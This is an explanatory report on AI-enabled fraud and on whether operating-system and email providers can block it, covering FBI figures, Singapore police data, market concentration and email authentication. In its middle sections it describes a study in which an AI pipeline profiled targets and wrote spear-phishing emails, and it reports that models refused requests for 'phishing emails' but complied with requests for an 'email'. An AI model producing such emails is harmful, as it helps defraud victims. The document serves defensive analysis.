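# Operating-system and email providers as choke points against AI-enabled fraud

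## AI-enabled fraud and the case for stopping it on platforms

A scam is a deception meant to get money from someone, or something that leads to money, such as a password or card number. Many scams now arrive on a device, as a text message, email, phone call, app or advertisement. Google, Apple and Microsoft make the operating systems on almost all phones and personal computers. They also run large email services and widely used web browsers. This puts them between scammer and victim at first contact, before any money has moved, and they have long used that position to filter out junk mail and fraud.

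AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which AI writes, speaks, personalises, translates or runs part of the scam. It has strengthened the argument that the few companies that provide operating systems and email, more than the police, banks or AI developers, should be the ones to stop scams.

Much of the work concerns phishing, in which a message poses as coming from a trusted party to get the reader to open a link or file, reveal credentials or pay. Companies look for it with classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a message, call, link or app is to be a scam. The company chooses a threshold score above which it blocks or warns. A false positive is an honest message, call or app treated as a scam, and a false negative is a scam that gets through. For any one classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more scams through.

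### One parcel scam, stage by stage

Fake parcel notices were the most reported text scam in the United States in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Like most scams, they have five stages: finding a target, first contact, conversation, a request for action, and payment.

AI does little to help scammers find targets for parcel-delivery scams, because so many people are waiting for a parcel that a list of phone numbers is enough. It helps more with spear phishing, where the scammer writes to a particular person and needs to know something about them first.

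The scam starts with a text message, usually in the name of the US Postal Service, reporting a problem with a delivery. Consumer Reports, the product-testing magazine, describes variants in which the recipient has missed a delivery or must update shipping preferences. A language model can help word the message, especially if the scammer writes the victim's language poorly. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen argue that language holds foreign gangs back less than it did, because models translate fluently and adapt messages to local habits.

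The parcel scam involves hardly any conversation. Scammers persuade victims with a link to a copy of the carrier's website, which may show the carrier's logo and an actual tracking number, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people. Other scams consist mostly of conversation. In the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers, the scammer makes contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app, moves the victim to a messaging platform, introduces a group of supposed experts and shows invented profits to draw out larger sums. Criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to carry on the conversations. Most of the labour goes into these conversations, so AI can save scammers the most there. According to the FBI, scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly,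 each of which looks different to its target.

In the parcel scam, fraudsters ask the victim only to confirm an address and pay a "redelivery fee". AI can help them build the web page for this, though copying a website never required AI. The fee is a pretext for taking more money. One caller to AARP's helpline paid 99 cents by credit card and later found a charge of $400.

AI contributes least at this last stage, where the money moves through card networks, bank transfers or cryptocurrency exchanges and other companies can intervene. Heiding and Lermen interviewed an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but the bank declined the transaction. The earlier stages mostly run through the phone, the inbox and the browser.

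### What the FBI counted

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that it tagged as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a business contact's account to redirect a payment, was second at $30 million, and the FBI's phishing and spoofing category accounted for only $10 million. However, IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing text that opened a long investment scam may well be counted under investment.

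IC3 applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that AI wrote or said anything. The resulting figure can be too low, because victims who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention AI. It can also be too high, because a complaint about a fake AI trading program counts under this rule even if people ran the whole scam.

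The FBI emphasises the first error, the undercount. It notes that investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, of which $632 million had a reported AI link, and concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI, so it cannot establish an undercount. An undercount is still plausible on other grounds.

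The 2025 figure can't be compared with earlier years because the FBI had not published one before, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct for victims who never file a complaint. It estimates that the true cost of all online scams and crimes is about seven times the reported sum, and that AI-enabled fraud accounts for $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The $6.3 billion is also about seven times the FBI's AI figure, so it seems to be based on the same tag and to have the same faults.

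According to the FTC, people lost $470 million to text scams in 2024, more than five times the 2020 level, even though the number of reports fell. Each successful scam seems to take more money than before. AI may have contributed, but the FTC's data do not separate its effect from other causes.

### Does AI make phishing better, or only cheaper?

Complaints cannot show whether AI makes scams more effective. Testing that requires sending comparable messages, made with and without AI, to people who do not know what they are getting. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 101 people recruited in 2024 through university flyers and mailing lists. The participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card, and learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and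 that a server had logged every click.

The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about 25. The control group got a lightly adapted version of an ordinary spam email about a research workshop. The second group got an email, written by human experts, in which a supposed researcher at a leading university offered a limited number of places on a project. For the third group, a program searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a personalized email from it, with no human involved. The same program produced the fourth group's emails, but the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending. Every link led to a harmless survey.

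In the control group, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for those written by AI alone, and 56% for those written by AI with human help.

The groups were small: the 12% represents three people, and a 95% confidence interval around the AI's 54% runs from roughly 35% to 71%. The gap between ordinary spam and the other three kinds of email holds up despite this uncertainty, but the evidence that the AI matched the experts is weaker. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake extended the link over the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The numbers are too small to show whether the mistake caused the difference, but it may have raised the experts' 54%.

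The control email was also barely personalised, while the AI emails drew on each person's own projects and interests, so the jump from 12% to 54% reflects personalisation as much as authorship. About 40% of the answers in the AI groups named personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with none in the control group. The AI made that personalisation almost free, and its profiles of the targets were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing by hand, while the program did it for about four cents.

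Heiding and colleagues use these costs to model a phisher's income. The expected revenue from one email is m × p × q, where p is the chance that the target clicks, q the chance that a click turns into money, and m the sum taken. They set m at $136, from industry estimates. Good data on q don't exist, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. At a click rate of 54%, one email is worth 136 × 0.54 × 0.0235, or about $1.73. An expert who spends half an hour on it gives up about $17 in wages at the average US rate, so the email loses money. The automated email costs five cents, including a share of the price of a web domain, and takes about a minute of someone's time.

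Automated phishing earns more than manual phishing at every value of q tested. Whether it also earns more than an honest job depends on the value assumed. At the lowest, 0.6%, even the automated phisher earns less than the average American worker. The experiment stopped at the click, so it did not measure how many of those people would have gone on to enter a password or pay.

The researchers sent the emails from domains they had bought for the purpose, with no exemption from any IT department, so the recipients' email providers filtered them as usual. Like a careful scammer, the researchers exchanged a few messages from each new domain beforehand and sent the emails in batches of ten. No provider blocked an AI-written email, but the experiment did not measure how often such mail reaches the inbox, because an email filed as spam would have looked the same as one that nobody clicked. In pilot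 tests, providers blocked several of the ordinary scam emails, and the researchers dropped those or softened the wording until the email passed. The 12% is therefore the click rate for ordinary scam emails that had already passed filtering, and scam mail not selected this way would presumably do worse.

The result also depends on the participants, who were students and university staff. Their work is easy to look up, and they get real invitations of the kind the emails imitated. Heiding and Lermen later sent AI-written phishing emails, without individual profiles, to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. Each person received up to three emails, so the rate per email was under 5%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got their messages within a few days of each other, which may have made them warier than usual. Even so, the contrast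 suggests that fluent text alone does not produce a 54% click rate. The models in both studies are out of date, and newer ones should research and write at least as well.

### Why the model that writes the email cannot stop it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that training models to refuse harmful requests, as developers already do, cannot stop AI-written phishing, however good the training. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they write. A typical one tells the recipient that a project has an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. Nothing in that text is malicious. The harmful content is on the linked web page or in the attachment, and the person requesting the email doesn't have to show either to the model. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to distinguish a phishing email from a colleague's reminder. It could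 refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would greatly inconvenience marketers and everyone else with honest uses.

Heiding and colleagues found that most models declined when asked outright for a phishing email, but most complied when asked simply for an "email".

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, they name email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses, which have existed for decades and have become fairly good. They think a model should still refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think a company hosting a model can often catch misuse after the fact, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal far more than a single request. A year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First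 Amendment Institute, they kept their main conclusion but granted that a model's refusals slow down casual offenders.

In the reply *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the options into controls on the training data, on what the model learns, and on the running system, meaning its inputs, outputs and actions.

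Applied to phishing, the first two kinds face Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since nobody can remove the ability to write phishing emails without also removing the ability to write email. The third kind is more promising, especially as AI takes over more of the scam. The program in the 2024 experiment looked up named strangers one after another, wrote to each under a false identity and recorded who clicked. A provider whose model runs that whole sequence can see much of the context that is missing from a single request. The models in the experiment never refused the research step, but providers do act on such patterns. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI reports having disrupted more than forty malicious networks, though they find these voluntary efforts inconsistent across providers.

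So the reply refutes the strong claim that safety never belongs in the model or the service around it, but it is weaker against the claim about phishing. A scammer can split the work among several services, or run an open model that no provider monitors, but the resulting email still has to reach someone's inbox.

If a phishing email reads like any other email, a downstream scanner that sees only its text cannot judge its intent any better than the model that wrote it. Heiding and Lermen similarly write that AI-based detectors cannot generally infer intent from content alone. Any advantage the scanner has must come from other information, such as who sent the message, where the link leads and how many other people received something similar. An email provider can see all of that, and the maker of a phone's operating system can see some of it.

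### The choke-point argument

A choke point is a place that most instances of an activity must pass through, and where the one or few parties that run it can stop them. The choke-point argument holds that email services and phone operating systems are choke points for AI-enabled fraud, so the effort to stop it should go mainly there. Banks could still query odd payments, and AI developers could still close abusive accounts. The argument works only if email and operating-system providers both handle most scam messages and can recognise and stop them.

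1. A few companies stand on most routes. A route is a channel by which a scammer reaches a person, such as email, SMS, a phone call, an app or an advertisement. The premise is that most attempts at fraud cross software which Google, Apple, Microsoft or a handful of others control.

2. Those companies can tell scams from honest messages, well enough to act on the judgement. They may do it by checking who the sender is, by classifying the content or by both.

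3. Scammers cannot cheaply disguise themselves or switch routes. Disguise means changing a scam until the classifier on the same route misjudges it, which is called evasion. Switching means taking the scam to another route or another victim, which is called displacement. Either one, if it is cheap enough, turns a blocked scam into a delayed one.

4. Blocking costs honest people little. The costs include false positives, such as a real delivery notice that never arrives, as well as any loss of privacy when software reads or listens to messages, and the power that a company gains by deciding who may reach whom.

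5. The companies will do it, or governments can make them. The victim bears the loss from a scam, and the company that could have blocked it usually does not, so the premise needs some other motive, such as competition for users, reputation or a legal duty.

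## What makes a company a choke point

The choke-point argument starts from the claim that most of the routes scammers use run through a few companies. The best-known search for such companies began with spam email and led to banks.

### The banks behind the spam

Much of the spam in 2010 advertised goods for sale. The spammer usually worked on commission, earning 30 to 50% of each sale from an affiliate program, a business that supplied the website, took the payment and arranged delivery. Each sale needed a domain name, a computer to host the site, a bank to collect the card payment and someone to ship the goods. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, set out to find which of these would be hardest for spammers to replace.

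Researchers gathered nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies and other partners, and others from computers on which the researchers ran the spammers' own software. Automated browsers visited the sites, and a program grouped those with similar pages. The researchers looked only at pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and traced about 365 million of the links to just 45 affiliate programs.

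The researchers attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time so that the card records would show which bank collected payment for the seller. Of these, 76 reached authorisation, and only 13 banks handled them. After weighting each program by the amount of spam that advertised it, the researchers estimated that three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

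Other parts of the chain were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, and just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. But a domain name could cost less than a dollar in bulk, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia at $5 to $10 per thousand, so a spammer could cheaply replace a lost domain or host. A merchant account, which a seller needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to set up. Levchenko and colleagues looked for intermediaries who would open one in under five days and found none. They also kept making purchases for four months after the study. Many programs still used the same bank, and among those that had moved, they found only one new bank.

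The researchers called the banks a bottleneck. "Choke point" came from a New York Times headline, which UC San Diego's *Spam study in the New York Times* (2011) reproduced. The 95% is an estimate, untested at the time, of how much trade would stop, at least for a while, if those three banks dropped these customers.

The result applies only partly to scams, because the spammers in the study sold real products. Of the 56 orders for which payment went through, 49 arrived. A shop that wants repeat customers and fears refund claims needs a stable account with a card network, but a scammer often doesn't. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), 80.8% of the scams reported there in the first half of 2026 involved self-effected transfers, meaning payments that victims made themselves after scammers deceived them. Some victims handed over cash, gold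 or luxury watches in person, and about 16% of the money lost was cryptocurrency.

The study is also an awkward precedent for treating the inbox as a choke point, because Levchenko and colleagues were telling defenders to look beyond it. They left email delivery out of their analysis because others had studied it thoroughly. They noted that most commercial anti-spam products already worked on delivery alone, and the spam kept arriving.

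### Position, market power and legal duty

A choke point differs from a monopoly. A monopolist has market power, roughly the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. The three banks in the spam study had thousands of competitors, but they mattered because few of those competitors would knowingly take customers who sold through spam. An electricity company may supply every home in a town, but it isn't a choke point for scam emails because it can't tell them from legitimate ones.

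The evidence on how few companies run phones comes largely from competition regulators, who collected it to study market power. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated both Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms for five years, after finding that each has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. In *The CMA's designation of Google's mobile ecosystem*, Google's senior competition director, Bethell (2025), called the decision disproportionate and argued that Google's systems had created "more choice, not less". That dispute is about competition, whereas the choke-point argument depends only on whose software the phones run. In most countries, someone who can choose among dozens of Android phones is still choosing among phones that run Google's software.

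A choke point resembles what lawyers call a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to liability that the law imposes on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant may be a gatekeeper in law without being much of a choke point, because a dishonest client can try another accountant if the first refuses to sign. A company can also be a choke point without having any legal duty to act. The two roles often coincide because regulators tend to recruit companies that are already well placed to stop misconduct. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Jonathan Zittrain argues that regulators have been able to conscript the companies that carry, host or index other people's content because those companies' ordinary business and technology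 already let them block material or identify wrongdoers.

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, finds Kraakman's definition too narrow for the internet because it focuses on the misconduct a gatekeeper could prevent and largely leaves out the rights of everyone else who depends on the gatekeeper. Laidlaw defines online gatekeeping as control over the flow, content and accessibility of information. A spam filter fits this definition fairly well, since it checks all messages, including legitimate ones, to decide which to block.

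### Four tests

A company, or a small group of companies, works as a choke point against scams if it meets four conditions. There must be few operators, so that action by a handful of organisations could cover most scams or most potential victims. They must be hard to avoid, so that a scammer who bypasses them has to spend a lot of money, wait a long time or give up many victims. They must not only carry the scam's messages but also hold information that distinguishes them from honest traffic. And they must be able to block or delay the scam, or warn the victim, before the money is out of reach.

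The banks in the spam study did well on all four. Investigators could identify the banks by making test purchases. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to blacklisted banks, and thought investigators could update the blacklist faster than a seller could find a new bank. They expected political resistance, but pointed out that American card issuers had already stopped settling some online gambling payments.

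Who picks the operator also matters. The spammers chose their own banks, so they could at least try to find a laxer one. Victims choose their own phone, mailbox and browser, usually long before the scam, and a scammer can't move an iPhone owner to Android to get a message through. The scammer can only try another route to the same phone, or another victim.

Seven kinds of company compare as follows.

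| | Few operators | Hard to avoid | Able to see the scam | Able to act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile operating systems | Yes, two in most countries | Yes, for anyone the scammer reaches by phone | Well in the maker's own apps, poorly in other companies' chats | Yes, by warning or blocking on the phone |
| Mailbox providers | Partly: a few giants and many small hosts | Yes for email, but the scammer can use another route | Yes: text, sender, links and volume | Yes, before anyone reads the message |
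| Browsers | Yes, three companies | Only if the scam needs a web page | The page and its address, little of what led there | Yes, if the address already looks suspicious |
| Messaging apps | Usually a few per country | Partly: the scammer can move to another app | Account behaviour; the text only without end-to-end encryption | Yes, though often after the first victims complain |
| Telephone companies | Usually a few per country | No: internet calls and chat apps go round them | Numbers and calling patterns, rarely the words | Yes, before the phone rings |
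| Advertising platforms | Yes, a few very large ones | Only if the scam starts with an advertisement | Yes: the advertisement, the advertiser and the payment | Yes, before the advertisement runs |
| Banks | Many worldwide, fewer per country | Partly: cash and cryptocurrency go round them | The payment and the payee, little of the story | Only at the last moment |

No row fully passes every test. Mobile operating systems do best on the first two, and mailbox providers and advertising platforms do best on the last two.

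### How the phone, the browser and the inbox became concentrated

Almost all UK adults have a smartphone or tablet, and almost all of those devices run Apple's or Google's platform. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025) puts Apple's share at 50 to 60% and Google's at 40 to 50%, giving ranges because the exact figures are confidential. Worldwide, Android accounted for 68.5% of mobile web traffic between January and September 2026 and Apple's iOS for 31.3%, according to StatCounter data compiled by MobiLoud (2026). StatCounter counts visits to websites that carry its tracking code, and those sites may not be typical. However, StatCounter's UK figures broadly agreed with the companies' own data when the CMA compared them.

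There used to be more smartphone operating systems. In 2009 Nokia's Symbian ran 35% of the world's active smartphones, according to *Appendix A* of the CMA's parallel decision on Google. BlackBerry reached 37% in the UK in 2011. By 2015 each had about 1% of the world market, and both later disappeared. Microsoft's Windows phones never got past 3% in the UK.

The CMA's main explanation is an indirect network effect. Developers write apps for the systems that have users, and users buy the phones that have apps, so a new system starts with neither. Microsoft and Amazon both failed despite having plenty of money. Users also rarely switch systems. The vast majority never consider it, and some who do worry about losing their data. Google also takes more than 90% of UK search advertising, so it can earn money from what people do on Android in a way a newcomer could not. The CMA does not expect Apple's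 position to change much in the next five years.

Most people use only one of the two systems, so a good scam filter from Apple doesn't protect Android users unless Google builds one too. In the UK in 2024, Apple sold 82% of the smartphones that cost over £600, while every new smartphone under £300 ran Android. A protection that only Apple offered would therefore go mostly to people with expensive phones.

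The duopoly does not extend to China, where Huawei's HarmonyOS ran 24% of smartphones sold in the second quarter of 2026, against 58% for Android and 18% for iOS, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Android's share also overstates Google's reach, because a manufacturer can ship Android without Google's services, as Huawei has done. A scam filter that Google distributes through its own apps would miss those phones.

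Browsers are about as concentrated as operating systems, and the same three companies dominate both. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's Chrome carried 68.6% of the world's human web traffic, Apple's Safari 17.8% and Microsoft's Edge 6.9%, about 93% in total, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). The figures come from the network company Cloudflare's Radar service and leave out pages that open inside other apps, although these make up "a huge chunk" of its data. A scam link tapped in a chat or social media app may well open that way. On iPhones, Apple still supplies the engine that displays the page, because it bans rival browser engines, but that does not mean it checks the address.

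Email has no comparable lock-in. Anyone can run a mail server, and a Gmail user can write to people on any other service. Many organisations have nonetheless moved their mail from their own servers to Google or Microsoft, partly to save trouble and partly because filtering works better at scale.

Of the 969 million links that Levchenko and colleagues received in the spam study, fewer than one in ten were distinct, and over a third led to those 45 programs. A single recipient sees one odd email, but a provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can see the same link arrive thousands of times within an hour and learn from the first few people who mark it as junk. A better filter then attracts more users, who supply more examples.

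Attackers can try to weaken the advantage a provider gets from its scale. In 2010 the operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, sent spam with links to millions of garbage domains to poison the blacklists that filters relied on. AI may weaken the advantage less visibly, because emails written separately for each recipient, like the AI's in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, give a provider little repeated wording to detect. The domain or the web page behind the link may still be the same across emails.

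### Where scams actually arrive

Singapore's police figures on how scammers contact people look quite different from market shares, which describe where people can be reached. In the first half of 2026, police recorded 16,821 scam cases. Scammers made contact through messaging platforms in 27.6% of them, social media in 26.7%, online shopping platforms in 11.2% and phone calls in 9.7%.

Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram accounted for 34.1% of Singapore's reported scam cases. The shopping site Carousell had another 1,555 cases and TikTok 1,244. Together, the three companies ran the platforms used in about half of the cases. This supports the idea that most scam routes pass through a few companies, but the leading ones here are not Google, Apple or Microsoft.

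Email is not among the top four contact methods for fraud in Singapore. In the United States, it was the method people named most often in fraud reports to the FTC in 2024, ahead of phone calls and text messages. Part of the difference is probably that Singaporeans do so much of their messaging on WhatsApp. Conclusions about email from either country may not hold in the other.

Case counts also don't show how much money is lost through each route. Business email compromise made up 262 of Singapore's cases, under 2%, but accounted for S$57.3 million, or 14% of all losses. Its losses had nearly tripled in a year, so a few very large thefts may have pushed the figure up. E-commerce scams made up 23% of cases but 2% of losses. A defender trying to reduce losses would give email more attention than its share of cases suggests, while one concerned only with the number of victims would start with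 shopping sites and social media.

Telephone companies have become weaker choke points because scammers can call or write over the internet, but some are still useful places to act. Singapore's police disrupted about 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in those six months, and about half belonged to two operators, SIMBA and StarHub. Most of StarHub's were with a single sub-brand.

The police figures record only how the scammer made contact, but many scams then pass through several companies' software. The Singapore Police Force describes parcel scams that work like the American ones but arrive through Apple's iMessage, from overseas numbers or from email addresses made of random characters. In some cases the scammers trick the victim into giving up a one-time passcode and add the victim's card to Apple Pay or Google Pay. If the victim has an iPhone and the scammer uses Apple Pay, Apple's software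 carries the message, displays the fake courier page and holds the stolen card. Apple then has three chances to stop the scam, which few other companies have.

### A scam inside an encrypted chat

Investment scams took more money in Singapore than any other kind, S$169.8 million in six months, and they often happen inside chat apps, where the phone's maker cannot easily see them. In a version the police describe as new, scammers post online advertisements offering free investment tips in the name of the National University of Singapore or the broker Moomoo. People who respond are invited to a WhatsApp group that poses as a community for learning to invest. One scammer plays the mentor and hands out stock picks, while others play grateful members. Once the victim is convinced, the mentor asks for a transfer to a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, or sends the victim to a fake trading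 website or app.

The platform that sells the advertisement sees the scam first, in plain text, and knows who paid for it. It cannot see the chat that follows, so it has to judge from an advertisement that may look much like an honest broker's.

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them, and Meta cannot read the text it relays. Meta can still see how accounts behave, for instance that a newly registered number has added dozens of strangers to a group, and it receives the messages that members report. If the advertisement ran on Facebook or Instagram, Meta is also the only company that holds both the advertisement and the chat group, so it is well placed to connect them. A scammer can break that link by advertising elsewhere or moving the group to Telegram.

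Apple and Google may know less about the chat than Meta does, even though their operating systems run on the victim's phone and display the decrypted messages. An operating system keeps each app's data separate from the others, which is one of the main protections against malicious software, and Apple or Google would have to make an exception to that rule to read the chat. Android makes a limited exception by checking chat notifications for signs of a scam. A notification typically holds a few lines of an incoming message, so it would rarely include the weeks of friendly stock tips that make the mentor believable, or anything the victim wrote back.

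A provider can see more of the fraud if the scammer sends the victim to a trading app. Apple allows apps on its UK phones only from its own App Store, so it can examine every app before a customer installs it, which would satisfy all four tests. Yet the Singapore police report that some victims downloaded fake investment apps from official app stores. Whoever reviewed those apps had the chance to stop them but failed to recognise them as fake, and a larger market share would not correct that error of judgement.

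If the mentor gives out an account number, the victim opens a genuine banking app and makes the transfer. The bank sees a customer who has logged in properly and wants to pay a new payee. It has no access to the chat, and unless someone has already reported the receiving account, the payment may look ordinary. The operating system has run every app involved, from the advertisement to the transfer, but may never have had clear evidence of the scam.

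## Checking who sent a message

Most of the scams described so far depend on a false name, such as that of the postal service, a broker or a bank. Sender authentication means technical checks that a message or call comes from the party it names. Because they ignore wording, using AI to write better emails doesn't help a scammer pass them. The checks are therefore a good place to start testing the choke-point argument's second premise, that the companies can tell scams from honest messages.

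### How a mail server checks one email

Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the From line. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, help the receiving server check that address. All three use records that the owner of a domain, such as bank.example, can publish in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory.

Suppose a scammer emails a Gmail user, posing as the user's bank, and asks them to log in through a link. The scammer has no access to the bank's systems but has typed the bank's address, "alerts@bank.example", into the From line.

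Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and Gmail checks whether the server delivering the message is on it. But Gmail finds the list by looking up the domain in the email's second sender address, which servers use to return undeliverable mail and readers rarely see. If the scammer writes bank.example there too, the check fails because the scammer's server is not on the bank's list. If the scammer writes mailer.example, a domain they own and whose list includes their server, the check passes.

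With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message, then attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving provider, such as Gmail, fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. A scammer without the bank's key cannot sign as bank.example, but can still pass the check by signing as a domain whose key they do have, such as mailer.example.

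A forged email can pass both SPF and DKIM while the reader still sees the bank's address. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by requiring the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, which engineers call alignment. A subdomain such as news.bank.example normally counts as a match for bank.example. If the From line has bank.example but both checks passed for mailer.example, the email fails DMARC.

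What Gmail does next depends largely on the bank. In its DMARC record, a domain's owner asks receiving servers to take no special action on failing mail ("none"), put it in the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject"). Google generally follows the owner's request, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. When Google follows a "reject" request, the user never sees the forged email. If the bank has chosen "none", the email goes through Gmail's ordinary spam filters, which may not catch it.

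Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. If the user's old university address forwards the bank's emails to Gmail, SPF fails because the university's server is not on the bank's list. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer to each message breaks the signature. Google therefore does not require alignment for forwarded and mailing-list messages.

### A rule for anyone who writes to Gmail

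These checks work only if domain owners publish the records, and for years many did not. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on mail to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). In the same piece Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, announced stricter rules for bulk senders, because attackers could hide among the many large senders with badly configured systems. Google and Yahoo both introduced such rules in February 2024.

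Google defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Mail from all of a domain's subdomains counts towards the total, and a sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, and the domain in the From line must match the one verified by SPF or DKIM. Their marketing emails must let people unsubscribe in one click. They should also keep their spam rate, the share of messages that users report as spam, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports per 5,000 messages.

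Yahoo's rules are similar, with the same 0.3% limit on complaints, but they apply to "a significant volume of mail" without giving a number, according to the email-marketing company GMass. Microsoft followed with similar rules in May 2025, according to the compliance checklist *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. These rules are a fair example of what a choke point can do. Without any government passing a law, a shop, charity or bank in any country had to change its DNS records if it wanted to reach large numbers of people at these providers.

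Google enforced its rules gradually, starting with temporary errors explaining what senders needed to fix. From November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, including permanent rejections. Mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or whose From line doesn't align, may now bounce or go to spam. Senders with no DMARC record face a milder listed penalty, which is losing access to Google's help with delivery problems, although Google also has an error code for slowing such mail down.

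The rules cover only mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, not to Google Workspace, the paid version for organisations. In July 2026, Berezin found in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that Workspace receives the mail for 21.8% of popular domains that accept email. Business email compromise mostly involves work mailboxes like these.

### What the rules achieved

According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported in October 2024 that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, that users had received 265 billion fewer of them that year, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same comparison, the number of these messages fell from roughly 408 billion to 143 billion.

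That is a large change in how people send email, but it doesn't measure fraud, because an honest shop that fixes its DNS records reduces the count of unauthenticated messages just as much as a scammer who gives up. Authentication helps against fraud more indirectly. Once nearly all honest bulk mail is authenticated, a provider can treat the rest harshly, with fewer false positives for the same amount of blocking.

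Outside researchers can count DMARC records, because DNS is public. The results depend heavily on which domains they count.

| Domains counted | Publish a DMARC record | Ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100,000, August 2026 | 58% | 37% |
| Top million, July 2026 | 46% | 22% |
| Top 1.8 million, early 2026 | 52% | 23% |
| 73.3 million, December 2025 | 15% | 2.5% (rejection only) |

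The figures for the top 100,000 domains come from Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, and those for the top million from Berezin. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, counted the top 1.8 million. The security company Red Sift counted the 73.3 million, and DMARCguard compares its results with the others. Some of the differences come from the lists and definitions, but obscure domains clearly have far less protection than popular ones. Raw totals are less reliable than these shares. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes surges of up to millions of records, for instance when a registrar publishes policies for all its domains. Many of these records disappear within a few quarters.

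Among EasyDMARC's 1.8 million domains, the number with a valid DMARC record grew from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in early 2026, according to a press release that Eagle Country carried. But Google accepts a policy of "none", and many owners stopped there. Berezin found that only 46.9% of the domains with a record enforced it, and that the share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the previous 30 days. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains only the "none" policy, with no request for the reports that would show the owner who is sending mail in the domain's name.

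Many owners have reason to hesitate because a company's mail may come from its own servers, a newsletter service, a payroll firm and a help desk. If the company asks for rejection before setting all of these up correctly, receiving servers will reject its own messages. Chenard advises owners to list their legitimate senders, collect reports, fix what fails and only then enforce. Small organisations find this harder than large ones.

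A stricter rule might have achieved more. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards and to move to "reject". Their DMARC adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). But the government had an advantage over Google because it was giving orders to its own agencies. If Google demanded "reject" from every bulk sender, it would risk losing a lot of legitimate mail, and its users would blame Gmail.

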